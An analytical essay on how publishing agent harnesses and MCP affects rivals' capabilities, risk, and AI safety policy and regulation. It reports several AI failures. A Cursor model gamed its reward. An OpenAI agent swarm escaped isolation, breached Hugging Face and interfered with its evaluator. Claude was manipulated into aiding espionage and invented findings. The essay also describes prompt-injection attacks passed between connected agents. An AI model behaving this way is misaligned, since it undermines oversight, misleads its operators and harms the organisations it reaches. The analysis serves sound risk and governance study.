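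The last question is how much sooner rivals get the gain than they would have anyway. If a rival would have built an equally good harness six weeks later, publishing it speeds the rival up by at most six weeks, however large the improvement. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gave some evidence in July 2023 that these delays are often short. People independently discovered chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model reasons step by step, several times within two months of GPT-3's release. Developers also built early agent tools like AutoGPT several times before such tools worked well.

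Christiano often felt that the causes people named for the pace of progress would together explain far more than 100% of its variation. This is a useful check on large claims about acceleration. Progress depends on researchers, chips, money, customer demand and ideas, so anyone who credits a single release with speeding up the field by a year leaves very little for these other causes to explain.

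### Applying the test to MCP

MCP mainly helps agent deployment. Any rival can use the same standard as Anthropic, and OpenAI has adopted it in ChatGPT, so its benefit to rivals is about as broad as it could be.

Newcomers probably gain the most from a shared standard, relative to their size. Without one, a large developer could still pay for a connector to every service its users wanted, but a small developer might have had to do without most of those connectors. A server written for Claude's users can also serve a rival's users, which makes it easier for customers to switch.

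The capability spillover is much smaller. A rival that needs a particular tool can write its own connector in days or weeks, and Perplexity reportedly went back to direct connections for its internal agents. The protocol may also save a rival a little work setting up practice tasks for reinforcement learning.

It is harder to judge how much sooner a standard arrived because of MCP. Every company selling agents had to connect them to outside software, so somebody else would probably have published a standard within a year or two, though the industry might have ended up with several incompatible ones. MCP could therefore have sped up the spread of connected agents by many months while barely advancing the best rival agent.

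### Applying the test to Claude Code

Claude Code could pass on capability more directly, because other developers' models can run in it. In the tests by Hu and colleagues, Qwen3.7-Max, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, did clearly better in Claude Code than with only a command shell. But the researchers' own simple harness gave the model most of the same benefit, so anyone who knew the standard components could already get that much without Claude Code.

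METR found no significant advantage for Claude Code over a bare loop, which suggests that there was even less to pass on to rivals for the tasks it tested. Much of the design is also common knowledge. Barbaste and colleagues found the same seven parts in every coding harness they read.

Rivals can also learn from a release that a product is worth building. OpenAI launched Codex less than three months after Anthropic previewed Claude Code, which is consistent with OpenAI starting work either before the preview or in response to it. If OpenAI had already started, the preview sped up Codex only slightly. If it started in response, the preview may have sped it up much more, since OpenAI might otherwise have put off building a coding agent.

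Proof that customers would pay for coding agents may well be the largest spillover, because it gave every developer a reason to spend more on them and to train models for them. Mowshowitz argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's strategy spurs on its rivals in general. Anthropic hopes that its example will pressure other companies to adopt good safety practices, which it calls a race to the top. Mowshowitz replies that because Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence, it induces others to join both races.

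Christiano expected this kind of effect to have diminishing returns, because the people most eager to build AI were already running short of chips, money and trained staff. That argument is more convincing for the largest developers than for companies that had not yet decided to build agents.

On this evidence, Claude Code probably gave rivals more capability than MCP did, though mostly because rivals learned from it where to invest. The harness itself seems to have saved a competent rival weeks or months of engineering. That range is an estimate based on the comparisons above, since nobody has measured the time saved.

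### Christiano's argument for accelerating agents

Even if a release speeds up rivals' agents, that might not be bad. Christiano argued in the same 2023 essay that accelerating language-model agents was neutral or perhaps mildly good. ARC Evals, the evaluation team that later became METR, had asked him to write it while deciding how much to publish about the abilities of the agents it tested. His main point was that better public understanding of AI reduces risk. As a "wild guess", he put the benefits of sharing information about capabilities at five to ten times the harm from the resulting acceleration.

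Christiano's argument about agents has two premises. The first is that early progress on agents slows later progress. In 2023 companies were spending billions of dollars on larger models. If they spent only millions on agents, and agents mattered a great deal to performance, many cheap improvements would be left unmade. This is an overhang, which he compared to dry tinder. As the incentive to build agents grew, companies would spend heavily and make the easy improvements all at once, when models were already more powerful. Making those improvements early leaves fewer for that later rush.

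Christiano gave a more extreme example to show why early progress can be safer. Suppose people had trained GPT-4 in 2012 for $250 million, with more researchers and worse computers. He thought this would have reduced risk overall because the field would have had much less room left to increase spending, making further progress slower and easier to regulate.

### The arithmetic of one day

Christiano guessed that speeding up AI progress by one day through better agents would slow it by half a day later, and that an extra day when AI systems are very powerful is worth about two days now. By then, researchers could study dangerous behaviour in systems closer to the ones that worry them, and governments tend to act on the capabilities they can see.

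Suppose some dangerous level of AI would otherwise arrive in 1,000 days. A better harness removes one day from the early part of that period, but it also uses up an easy improvement, so later progress takes half a day longer. The dangerous level then arrives after 999.5 days.

Let r be the time returned later for each day lost now, and let v be the value of a later day relative to a day now. The net effect, measured in today's days, is

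rv − 1.

With Christiano's guesses, this is 0.5 × 2 − 1 = 0, so the trade breaks even. He was sympathetic to any r from 0 to 0.9, and thought later days might be worth much more than two. The result is very sensitive to both numbers:

| Days returned later (r) | Net effect if v = 1 | Net effect if v = 2 | Net effect if v = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 0.25 | −0.75 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | +1 |
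| 0.75 | −0.25 | +0.5 | +2 |
| 0.9 | −0.1 | +0.8 | +2.6 |

At v = 2, his range for r gives results from a loss of a full day to a gain of 0.8 days. Without a much better estimate of r, the calculation can't show whether accelerating agents is good or bad. It does show that a day of acceleration doesn't necessarily mean losing a full day of preparation.

There is some weak evidence that r is low. In 2023 a researcher at AI Impacts, a group that studies technological trends, described unpublished work on past advances in AI and other technologies. Large advances seemed to have no effect on the percentage rate of progress afterwards. If the same is true of agents, a large advance would not slow later progress, and r would be about zero. But the researcher called the work very preliminary, with a small dataset and no rigorous statistics. Most of the trends were also still growing exponentially,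 whereas Christiano's argument is about a field running out of easy improvements.

### Why Christiano thought agents were safer

Christiano's second premise was that an agent built from steps people can read is safer than an equally capable larger model that does the same work internally. In the agents of 2023, a harness prompted a model for one step at a time, and the model generated a step that a person might sensibly take next. People could inspect each step and intervene.

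Better agents would also let developers reach a given level of performance with weaker models. Christiano thought this would reduce the risk of deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training while pursuing some other goal. In his view, this risk grows with the complexity of the model that developers train as a single unit, so moving some of the work into a human-written harness should reduce it.

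If the overhang argument holds, accelerating agents is roughly neutral, and any safety advantage makes it positive. Christiano guessed that the overall effect was positive, but he was hesitant about deliberately accelerating agents to improve safety and strongly discouraged anyone from trying. Commercial researchers were already looking for the same improvements, so a safety researcher would add little.

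### The reply that agents would be trained end to end

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, accepted that sharing information about capabilities was probably good but rejected the second premise. He expected developers to train agents end to end, giving a model a whole task in a complicated environment and rewarding it for the final result. The model would then plan internally, in whatever way earned the reward, and nothing would keep it to steps that people had designed. Habryka thought this was among the worst ways to build agents if the goal was to make them safe.

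Habryka also doubted that harnesses which split a task among several model calls helped much, and he knew of no fair example in which they beat a well-written prompt. Another commenter suggested Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft by writing code, whose performance fell when its creators removed parts of its harness. Habryka agreed it was a good example but suspected that OpenAI would rely mostly on reinforcement learning if it wanted to solve the same problem.

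Christiano replied that he expected the advantage of reasoning step by step and using tools over answering at once to keep growing, and he guessed that end-to-end training would make at most a marginal difference. He also predicted that agents trained this way would still divide tasks into pieces people could understand and use tools designed for people, at least on the surface. He clarified that his argument was about improving harnesses and did not cover better ways of training agents on whole tasks.

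That clarification makes the argument easier to defend but less useful for judging a real release. Developers now train models inside harnesses, so a better harness can also help end-to-end training. A developer who publishes a harness can't control which of the two ways rivals use it.

### The 2025 overhang debate

The dispute resumed in 2025 over whether large improvements remain unused. Gabriel Alfour, who had studied open-source models at the AI company Conjecture, argued in *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad* (2025) that developers were moving on to new models before they understood the old ones. When GPT-3 was released, people did not know about most of the abilities it is now known to have. Later models presumably have undiscovered abilities too, and companies spend far more on building the next model than on studying the last one.

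This is a problem for safety rules that take effect when a test shows that a model has passed a capability limit. If testers get less out of a model than later users will, the model may already be well past the limit by the time a test shows it. Alfour also acknowledged that research into the overhang can make the problem worse, because it finds ways to make models more capable.

Alfour and Christiano agreed that an overhang is dangerous but drew different lessons from it. Christiano saw it as a reason to worry less about early improvements to agents. Alfour contrasted the present race with a world in which a company started on its next model only once it was confident it had got all it could from its existing ones.

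Several commenters doubted that the overhang was large. One thought it had stayed the same or shrunk since GPT-4, because reinforcement learning had already drawn out much of the easily reached capability. This commenter suggested estimating the remaining overhang on messy real-world tasks by conservatively assuming that models could do as well on them as on the tasks they practise in training. Using vastly more computing power on each task might produce results six to twelve months early, but they would cost too much to be practical.

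Alfour claimed that coding agents such as Claude Code and Cursor programmed much better than models alone, mainly because of their harnesses. A critic asked why he thought so, noting that Claude 4 Opus scored 67% on SWE-bench with only a command shell and 74% with what was apparently a fuller setup. By that comparison, the fuller setup prevented about a fifth of the failures. Alfour answered only that Claude Code and Cursor exist for a reason. The critic then pointed out that METR had worked hard on its own harnesses and gained little compared with waiting six months for developers to train their models better.

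METR's 2026 comparison supports the critic on familiar programming tasks, but Alfour had a better case on other tasks. Another commenter in the debate saw far fewer mistakes from Claude Code than in Vending-Bench, where an agent runs a simulated vending-machine business, and blamed the gap partly on how little effort had gone into harnesses for tasks like the latter. ARC-AGI-3 later provided a clear example, when two existing settings nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on its public games. That large improvement had been available to anyone who switched them on.

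Evidence from particular tasks suggests that the overhang is small where developers have competed hardest and can be large where few have tried. This evidence is more informative than Alfour's general argument about people who couldn't think of any untapped ability. He argued that they couldn't have named the techniques of 2025 three years earlier either, so their failure to name the next ones was weak evidence against an overhang. He was right that it was weak evidence, but the same argument would work at any date and for an overhang of any size.

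### How the premises held up in 2025 and 2026

Christiano's first premise depended on agents being neglected, as he noted in a footnote. If everybody sped up every part of AI by one day, powerful AI would arrive one day earlier, so the average r over all forms of progress must be zero. Fields with little investment are above that average because they can expand easily later. Heavily funded fields are below it and can even have a negative r, which means that a day saved now brings powerful AI forward by more than a day.

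Coding agents are no longer neglected. They account for much of Anthropic's revenue growth, according to Hindustan Times, and developers train models specifically to run in them. By Christiano's reasoning, r for coding harnesses should have fallen since 2023. He thought r was probably above zero for all software progress, so r for harnesses may still be positive, but 0.5 now looks too high.

The value of v has probably fallen as well. Christiano was comparing 2023 with a future in which AI was very powerful and governments were paying attention. By September 2026, Amodei was asking the industry to slow down, partly because of AI's growing role in building its own successors, according to Outlook India. A day in late 2026 is already, at least in part, one of the valuable later days. If, for illustration, r is 0.2 and v is 1.5, each day of acceleration loses a net 0.7 days. With that r, a later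 day would have to be worth five of today's for acceleration to break even.

The same investment also makes each new harness less harmful, because a field with few easy improvements left is harder to accelerate. If releasing a slightly better coding harness brings rivals forward by only an hour, losing 70% of that hour hardly matters. The argument is now a weaker justification for accelerating coding agents, but most individual releases also need less justification than before.

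The evidence for Christiano's second premise is mixed. Habryka correctly predicted how developers would build agents. Reinforcement learning on whole tasks is now standard. Its effect is more than marginal, judging by the gains in bug fixing that Luo and colleagues recorded.

Christiano was right about what the agents would look like from outside. They still write out shell commands, edit files and call tools by readable names. A person can usually see what an agent did at each step, even though training has shaped its choice of steps in ways nobody designed.

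He was too optimistic about reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward without doing what its developers wanted. In 2023 he thought agents might become as useful as people before any serious form of it appeared. Cursor's model learned to make invalid tool calls deliberately to avoid being penalised for failure. In a more serious case, a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. According to Outlook India, Amodei cited the swarm's attempts to interfere with the system evaluating it. These agents also worked through readable tool calls, so readable steps don't prevent such behaviour, although they may help people discover it.

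Christiano's case is now strongest for kinds of work that developers have neglected, where r may still be high. A harness for running a small business might use up an overhang that would otherwise grow with every new model. It would also help rivals more than another coding harness would, because fewer of them would already have something as good.

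## What each kind of acceleration does to risk

The harm a release does depends on the kind of acceleration as well as who benefits from it. Wider use mainly multiplies the harms that agents already cause, while a capability gain can enable harms that no agent could cause before.

### More incidents or new ones

Suppose companies give an agent 100,000 programming jobs a month, and in one job out of 10,000 it deletes data that nobody has backed up. That comes to ten losses a month. If a new protocol brings in ten times as many jobs and the error rate stays the same, the agent will delete data about 100 times a month.

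Suppose criminals also try 2,000 times a month to break into company networks with this agent, which isn't good enough to succeed. Ten times as many attempts would still produce no break-ins. But if a new harness lets the agent succeed once in 1,000 attempts, the original 2,000 attempts would produce about two break-ins a month.

The expected damage from each kind of harm is

N × q × L,

where N is the number of uses, q is the chance of harm per use, and L is the average loss per incident. A deployment gain raises N. A capability gain can raise q from zero, which no increase in N can do.

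A capability gain can do less harm than an increase in use, since a better agent may also make fewer mistakes. Suppose each deletion costs $10,000 and the new harness halves the number of deletions. If a break-in costs $5 million, total monthly damage rises from $100,000 to $10.05 million, about ten times the damage from the tenfold increase in use. If a break-in costs only $20,000, it falls to $90,000.

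The loss per incident can also change as use spreads. An agent that misreads an invoice while drafting a summary wastes somebody's time, but the same mistake may send money to the wrong account if the agent has a payment tool. Connecting an agent to one of the payment servers that Stein counted raises L without changing how well the agent reads invoices.

It is also hard to distinguish a harm that can't happen from one that rarely happens. If 100,000 jobs pass without a particular kind of accident, its true rate could still be as high as three in 100,000, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a million jobs a month would produce 30 accidents. People would probably call this a new danger, although the agent could have caused such accidents all along.

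### Earlier warning from wide use

Developers learn what to fix from accidents, which happen sooner when agents are used more widely. Suppose a flaw causes one incident per 100,000 jobs and takes 30 days to repair once somebody notices it. At 1,000 jobs a day, the first incident happens after about 100 days, and the developer finishes the repair around day 130. At 10,000 jobs a day, the first incident happens after about 10 days, and the developer finishes the repair around day 40. If the developer plans to release a much stronger model on day 60, it will finish the repair in time only with the faster rollout.

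Heavier use brings an earlier repair but also more incidents. While the developer works on the repair, the agent causes an average of 0.3 further incidents at the lower level of use and three at the higher one, for totals of 1.3 and 4. If the developer cuts use back to 1,000 jobs a day after the first incident, the total is 1.3 and the repair still arrives by day 40. A company that hosts its own model can cut use this way, but nobody can recall a model once its weights are public.

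This benefit disappears if the first incident is already a catastrophe, if nobody notices the incident, or if the people who notice do nothing. Lessons from weak agents also may not apply to strong ones. A company might get used to catching an agent's clumsy mistakes and then miss its successor's subtler ones.

### An espionage campaign built from existing tools

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. The operators got Claude to help by claiming to work for legitimate security firms and by splitting the work into tasks that looked harmless on their own.

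Claude Code was already on the market, and most of the other software was standard open-source security tools. The group's own programming was mainly for MCP servers that connected Claude to these tools. Anthropic describes this work as "integration rather than novel capabilities". On that description, the campaign was a deployment gain, in which existing abilities reached a hostile user. Cyber espionage is also an old kind of harm.

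According to Anthropic, people did only 10 to 20% of the work. If so, the same staff could run five to ten times as many operations as without AI. PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* notes that critics doubted the share of work credited to AI. Claude exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up, for example by reporting login details that didn't work, so the operators had to check its results.

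But the campaign probably also depended on capability gains. The group's framework was a harness, and if it ran intrusions with less human help than any earlier setup, it raised P* for that kind of work when it first succeeded. Anthropic believes this was the first documented cyberattack that AI carried out at scale largely without human intervention, though an earlier one may have gone unreported.

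When it announced the findings, Anthropic also said its evaluations had shown cyber capabilities doubling in six months. The same connections might have been much less useful with a model from a year earlier. MCP seems to have been replaceable, since an agent with a command shell can run many such tools directly.

Wide use brought a warning in this case. Because Claude ran as a hosted service, Anthropic could detect the activity, ban the accounts and notify the affected organisations. It also improved its classifiers for detecting such misuse. If the group had run an open-weight model on its own computers, no developer could have done the same. IAPS's *The Emergence of Autonomous Cyber Attacks* points out that the operation's actual impact is unknown, so it is uncertain how much harm came with the warning.

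### Malicious instructions between connected agents

An attacker can hide instructions in text that an agent will read, a technique called prompt injection. In 2026, the independent researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin showed that connected agents can pass such instructions to one another. According to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты могут передавать друг другу вредоносные команды через MCP* (2026), he demonstrated this on systems linked to Google, JPMorgan Chase, the software companies Weaviate and Rapid7, and the French and US governments.

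For example, somebody might plant an instruction in a bug report. The agent that reads the report could pass the instruction on as a routine task to an agent with access to customer records. That agent might refuse the request if it came from outside, but accept it from another agent in the company. Infobae's *El nuevo peligro de la IA* (2026) explains that such attacks are hard to detect because each agent may be doing what its designers intended.

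Mohiuddin calls this class of attack "protocol pivoting" because the attacker enters through one protocol and exploits the trust built into another. Markus Vervier, of the security firm X41 D-Sec, considers it essentially a form of prompt injection. If he is right, the harm is of a known kind, and connecting more agents creates more places for it to happen. A company that connects its agents for the first time still takes on a danger it didn't have before, even though P* hasn't changed.

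Incidents can also grow faster than use because agents are connected to each other. If each of n agents accepts tasks from all the others, there are n(n − 1) routes by which a bad instruction can pass from one agent to another. Ten agents have 90 routes and 100 agents have 9,900, which is 110 times as many. Real networks have fewer connections, but connections can still grow faster than the number of agents. Companies can reduce the danger by making every agent check internal requests as strictly as external ones, a principle called zero trust.

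These were a researcher's demonstrations, so they revealed the flaws with little harm. The flaw in Rapid7's tool scored 2.7 out of 10 for severity, and the one in Google's scored 8. Both companies have fixed them.

A shared standard also lets one mistake affect many users at once. Suppose 1,000 companies each write their own connector, and each connector has a 5% chance of a serious flaw. About 50 companies will have a problem. If they all use one library with the same 5% chance, usually none of them will have a problem, but one time in 20 all 1,000 will. The average number affected is still 50, but a very large failure is much more likely.

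ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector* covers a dispute over a possible flaw of this kind. OX Security claimed in April 2026 that a weakness in MCP's official code put up to 200,000 servers at risk. Anthropic did not consider it a valid vulnerability, because the user has to approve the change involved, but later advised developers to use caution with some types of connection.

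OX Security replied that tens of thousands of developers couldn't be expected to find and deal with the problem separately. A single correction to shared code can protect everyone who installs it, but the maintainers have to agree that something needs correcting.

OX Security later analysed 542,207 open-source software components, including MCP servers and agent skills. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* reports that 22% of the MCP servers OX Security flagged contained prompt injections or tool descriptions written to mislead an agent. The company could identify a source owner for only 70% of MCP servers, compared with 93% of packages on npm, a large library of JavaScript code.

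The 22% applies only to servers OX Security had already flagged, so it doesn't show how common the problem is, and the company has a commercial interest in the subject. But its explanation fits a deployment risk well. The company's research lead says an agent "already has the permissions it needs", so the attacker only has to get the agent to use them.

### Harm before any public release

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 began in OpenAI's own tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's models got around controls meant to isolate them from the internet, then compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and of Hugging Face's systems. The main cause was an unreleased research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, and the models were running with reduced safeguards.

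No customer had access to this model, so wider public use can't explain the incident. The model's ability probably contributed, since OpenAI calls it highly capable, but so did the weak isolation. Only testing released models under the same conditions could show whether the harm required a more capable model.

In 2023, Sharkey and colleagues warned that the distinction between training and deployment is an imperfect guide to risk, because a system can have dangerous affordances while it is still in training.

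CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that the behaviour emerged more than two months before the intrusion. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. Wider use might have produced more warnings, but they would have helped only if someone had responded.

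OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* concludes that the guardrails in the company's public products would have flagged the incident as unsafe. A model can therefore have weaker safeguards inside a company than outside it. Musk's idea of withholding new capabilities from the public while research continues would prevent outsiders from misusing them, but wouldn't protect anyone from accidents during the developer's own work.

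### What capability thresholds cover

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the published policies of twelve AI companies. Nine of them set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which the company promises stronger safeguards. These thresholds depend on what the model can do, so a tenfold increase in use does not cross one. But Google DeepMind lists the scope of a deployment among the factors it may consider when judging whether its safeguards are adequate.

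A threshold applies to a harness only if the tests include one. Seven of the twelve policies state an intention to elicit a model's full capabilities during testing. These were the relevant terms at three leading developers in December 2025:

| Policy | Harness used in tests | Reasons for a new assessment |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, version 2 | The best scaffolds available at the time | A new agent system that substantially advances the frontier, or a significant change in how a model is deployed |
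| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | Suitable scaffolding, to reflect systems that people will probably build with the model | A later version of the model with meaningful new capabilities or materially better performance |
| Anthropic, version 2.2 | Scaffolding that a realistic attacker could obtain | A fourfold rise in effective compute, or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and other elicitation methods |

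Anthropic replaced version 2.2 with version 3.0 in February 2026, so its row describes an earlier commitment.

All three companies recognised that a harness could change the result, but none of these terms sets a measurable minimum standard for one. OpenAI aimed for the strongest existing harnesses, while Google DeepMind also tried to anticipate later ones. Anthropic's standard depended on what an attacker could realistically obtain.

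One of OpenAI's highest thresholds covers a model that can do dangerous biological work when connected to tools and equipment. Connecting a model to new tools or equipment could therefore move it over that threshold without any change to its weights.

The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has stricter wording on elicitation. Signatories commit to using methods that are at least state of the art, such as adapting the scaffolding, tools and amount of computation available during a test. They must also define risk tiers by model capabilities, and may add other metrics. If the risks are unacceptable, or a signatory can reasonably foresee that they soon will be, it must take measures before going ahead.

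A developer who tested a model with a poor harness would fall short of the Code's standard. But a test that meets the standard when it is run can look weak a few months later because the state of the art has advanced.

California's Senate Bill 53 comes closer to covering the Hugging Face incident. It requires large developers to describe how they review risk assessments and safeguards before they deploy a model or "use it extensively internally". But a developer might argue that an evaluation is meant to find out the risk and doesn't yet count as extensive use.

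### When a new harness follows the test

A better harness can overturn a finding that a model can't do something, but not a finding that it can. Suppose a developer tests a model in February and it completes 20% of a set of dangerous tasks, below the developer's threshold of 50%. In June another company releases a harness in which the same model, with unchanged weights, completes 55%, so the February conclusion no longer holds.

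OpenAI's policy allows for this by treating any single test as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what a model may do in real use, but that doesn't ensure a retest. Under Anthropic's former six-month rule, the developer in this example might not have repeated the full test until August. OpenAI's examples of what requires a new assessment concern its own systems and deployments, so they don't clearly cover an outsider's harness. Google DeepMind's rule refers to later versions of a model, but the June harness would run the old version.

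How quickly a test becomes outdated probably depends on the kind of work. METR found no significant advantage for Claude Code or Codex over simpler harnesses on familiar programming tasks, so a careful test of that work may remain valid for some time. But changing the harness added more than 35 points on the ARC-AGI-3 games. A test of unfamiliar, long-running work in a minimal harness is therefore much less trustworthy.

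A protocol like MCP shouldn't change a model's success rate on a test if the testers had already connected every relevant tool by hand. But suppose they left out a tool because an ordinary criminal would have needed months to connect it. Once anyone can install a ready-made server for that tool, the reason for leaving it out no longer holds. P* hasn't risen, since an expert could always have connected it, but the test now underestimates what a realistic attacker can do. Its safety conclusion may therefore be wrong, even though only deployment has improved.

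Connecting an agent to new tools can also make earlier tests of its safeguards out of date. An agent that ignored malicious text in the five tools its developer tested may still obey it in a sixth. The developer would have to repeat that part of the test even if the agent were no better at any dangerous task.

### The safety buffer

To leave a margin for later improvements, Davidson and colleagues proposed that developers test a model with the best enhancements available and apply protective measures at a lower level of capability than the one they consider dangerous. In the earlier example, a company might act at 30% instead of 50%. The model's February score of 20% would still be too low to trigger those measures, and the June harness would then take it past both levels.

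Anthropic's 2023 policy built a buffer into its scoring by counting a task as passed if the model succeeded 10% of the time, and a threshold as met once the model had passed half of the tasks. This is less strict than it sounds, because an attacker who can check the results and try again needs only 22 independent attempts to turn a 10% success rate into a 90% chance of at least one success.

A buffer works best when the next harness makes a model more reliable at something it already does occasionally. It works badly when the model goes from never succeeding to nearly always succeeding, as Qwen3-8B did on the *Blow Out* question, because there are no occasional successes to detect beforehand. A buffer wide enough to cover every such jump would restrict many harmless models.

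Davidson and colleagues accept that a developer who monitors how people use a model may need less of a buffer. The developer could watch for dangerous enhancements and respond by limiting features or access, much as Anthropic did when it banned the espionage group's accounts. This option exists only for hosted models. If a model's weights are public, the developer has to choose the buffer before release and can't correct it afterwards.

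Davidson and colleagues also argue that rules triggered by large training runs will miss many enhancements. They cite an estimate that the computing used to train GPT-4 cost about $50 million. An enhancement that takes 1% as much computing would cost about $500,000, and many cost far less. A harness may require no training, so a regulator who tracks large orders of AI chips would not detect it.

### Auditing every new affordance

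Sharkey and colleagues propose auditing any decision to expand a system's affordances, including a decision to give it more users. A developer would release a system in stages, perhaps first to researchers who test it for dangers and only later to the public, with an audit before each stage. They expect sudden jumps in distribution to be risky because these abruptly expand what a system can reach in practice, even if the system itself is the same.

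Unlike a capability threshold, this proposal covers deployment gains. It would also cover many new harnesses because, according to the paper, a change to a system prompt might justify another audit. The skills that MCP servers now supply would presumably raise the same question, since the servers' owners can revise the instructions at any time.

The number of changes makes auditing difficult. Stein collected 19,388 public MCP servers, so an auditor who checked one a day would need 53 years. Checking combinations would take far longer, since there are about 188 million possible pairs. Users also add servers themselves, often without any decision by the model's developer.

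A practical version of the proposal would probably have to audit types of access. For example, an auditor could examine an agent product when it first becomes able to make payments, and leave individual payment servers to ordinary security checks. This would catch a large change in how much harm a mistake can do, but it could miss one badly written server. Audits that covered test environments could also have helped in the Hugging Face case, because an auditor would have had a reason to check, before the tests began, how well the models were isolated.

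### Rules for models, uses or companies

Deciding what a rule should apply to is a separate problem. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, published by the Carnegie Endowment, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that rules aimed at models miss much of the danger, because capabilities and risks increasingly come from scaffolding and from the computing power used to run a system. Their main example is California's SB 1047, which would have applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The governor vetoed the bill in September 2024.

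In the same month, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small reasoning model that outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below the bill's limit. Ball and Ramakrishnan also describe systems in which dozens or hundreds of small models work in parallel. Each model could be below the limit, but that wouldn't make the whole system less dangerous than one large model.

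The EU Code partly answers this objection, because a rule that applies to models can still require testing them with strong scaffolding. But nobody has to run those tests on models outside the rule, so the objection still holds for them.

Basing a rule on dangerous capabilities instead of training compute would create a different problem. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that if legal duties begin only once a developer finds a dangerous property, the developer has a reason not to look for it. A developer could easily avoid finding it by testing with a weak harness.

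Rules about how people use AI might suit deployment gains better than rules for models, because they apply wherever the use takes place. But Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that such rules can be at least as burdensome as rules for models. They cite HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill that would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI systems that affect access to jobs, loans and other services. They argue that the bill's wording was so broad that a business advertising a job on social media might have had to assess the platform's algorithm.

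The burden of use-based rules grows with adoption, since each new business has to repeat the paperwork. Users are also in a poor position to detect problems such as deception, which may come from the model's training.

Ball and Ramakrishnan instead propose regulating frontier companies. Their sample text applies to any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development. Regulators could then examine a company's security, internal testing and harnesses along with its models. Such a law would have covered the OpenAI work that led to the Hugging Face incident, regardless of the model's size and even though the model was unreleased.

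A company-level law would be less useful for the MCP flaws, because many companies that write servers spend far less than $1 billion on AI research. A small company could also build the best harness for somebody else's model without being covered by the law. Ball and Ramakrishnan don't want company-level rules to be the only ones, and these cases would need others. A law could require the developer of a hosted model to watch for dangerous new setups and retest when one appears. The developer of a model with public weights could also retest, but it couldn't withdraw access if the result were bad.
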